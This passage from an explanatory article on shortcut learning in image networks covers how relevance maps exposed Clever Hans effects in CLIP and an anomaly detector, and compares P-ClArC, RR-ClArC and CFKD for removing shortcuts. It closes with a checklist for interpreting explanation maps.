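The logo had a large effect only on CLIP. The researchers almost eliminated the drop without retraining CLIP by removing the channels that responded most to text in an early layer. The photos with people may simply be harder, since the supervised network also lost 2 points on them, but Barlow Twins lost 7.5.

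The researchers attribute these shortcuts mainly to the training tasks. Text and faces help CLIP match photos with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photo, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them.

### Shortcuts without a location

The same study examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects that measures how far a product photo is from the nearest photos of intact products. LRP maps mostly highlighted the defects, but some relevance was spread thinly over the background. A pixel map can't show what such scattered relevance has in common.

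The researchers therefore also divided the relevance among frequencies, from smooth changes across the image to fine detail. Suppose two pixels differ from those of an intact product by 3 and 1. The squared distance is 10, with 9 from the first pixel and 1 from the second. The same distance also splits into 8 for the part the two differences share, which is the smooth pattern, and 2 for the contrast between them, which is the fine one. Dividing the relevance this way changes the explanation but not the detector's output.

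Much of the background relevance came from high frequencies. This suggested that the detector would fail without fine detail, so the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photos, which smooths out such detail. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring all images before detection raised the score to 0.93 with the new shrinking method.

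*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found Clever Hans effects in every anomaly detector it studied, and reduced them by combining several detectors. The preprint came later but claims to be the first to show that these effects are widespread in unsupervised learning.

### Correcting a network

Delzer and Bender compared methods for removing known shortcuts when data is scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, and only eight of these showed a given class without its usual shortcut. In the simplest dataset, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness almost always predicted the answer. A ResNet-18 scored 97.5% on validation images with the same shortcut. On test images where background and class were unrelated, it scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

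Two of the methods look for a direction $v$ in a layer's activations that separates images with the shortcut from images without it. P-ClArC replaces each image's component along that direction with the average for shortcut-free images:

$$a' = a - v v^\top (a - z)$$

Here $a$ holds the image's activations, $z$ is the average, and $v$ has length 1. If $v$ is (0, 1), activations of (2, 5) and an average of (3, 1) give (2, 1). RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to changes along $v$.

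Both methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and SpRAy can provide them. Labeling is the only step that uses relevance maps. The third method, CFKD, generates altered images that change the network's answer, and a teacher checks whether the true class changed too. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. "Even" means the shortcut was rare in one class and common in the other, and "uneven" means it was rare in one class and present in half the images of the other.

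| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, even | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, uneven | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces, even | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue from two hospitals, uneven | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
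| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

With SpRAy's labels, P-ClArC improved accuracy on all five datasets, though by only 1.1 points on the tissue images. RR-ClArC improved it on four and lowered it on the follicles. CFKD did best overall, but it used a teacher trained on balanced data, and Bender is one of its developers. The validation sets mostly had only two images for each rare combination, so the choice of settings depended partly on chance.

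These datasets are also the ones on which SpRAy worked. Delzer and Bender left out four others, including both versions of a hair-color dataset in which the shortcut was gender, because they couldn't get usable labels. In the smiling-face dataset, the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 non-smiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. In one set of tissue images, it grouped the images by a black bar that partly covered a few of them instead of by the hospitals' different color casts.

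Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers, who knew what they were looking for, picked out clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know what to look for would have found the same clusters. The horse tag was a much easier case because it was either present or absent, stayed in the corner and appeared in a fifth of the horse photos.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, 2025) is more favourable, reporting that a related framework found and reduced shortcuts in four medical datasets, including shortcuts in vision transformers.

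### What to check when handed a map

These cases suggest an order of checks for someone who has a map and wants to know what the network relies on.

1. **Find out which output the map explains.** The X-ray maps explained why two images had similar features. They didn't explain the diagnosis, which came from a separate classifier.
2. **Find out which rules produced it.** In the dataset of smiling faces, a bold watermark counted against "not smiling", and signed LRP maps showed this. RAP could show the same watermark in red, because it ranks influence regardless of direction.
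3. **Make a map for a second class.** The channel for keyboard keys had positive relevance for "laptop" and negative relevance for "remote control", so comparing classes shows what a feature supports. If the two maps are almost the same, the method may be class-insensitive. Such a method can hide a shortcut by highlighting the most active object whichever class it explains.
4. **Change the suspected feature and run the network again.** Remove it from images that have it, add it to images that don't, and make a similar edit elsewhere as a control. If relevance is spread over the whole image, change a property such as brightness, color or sharpness instead.
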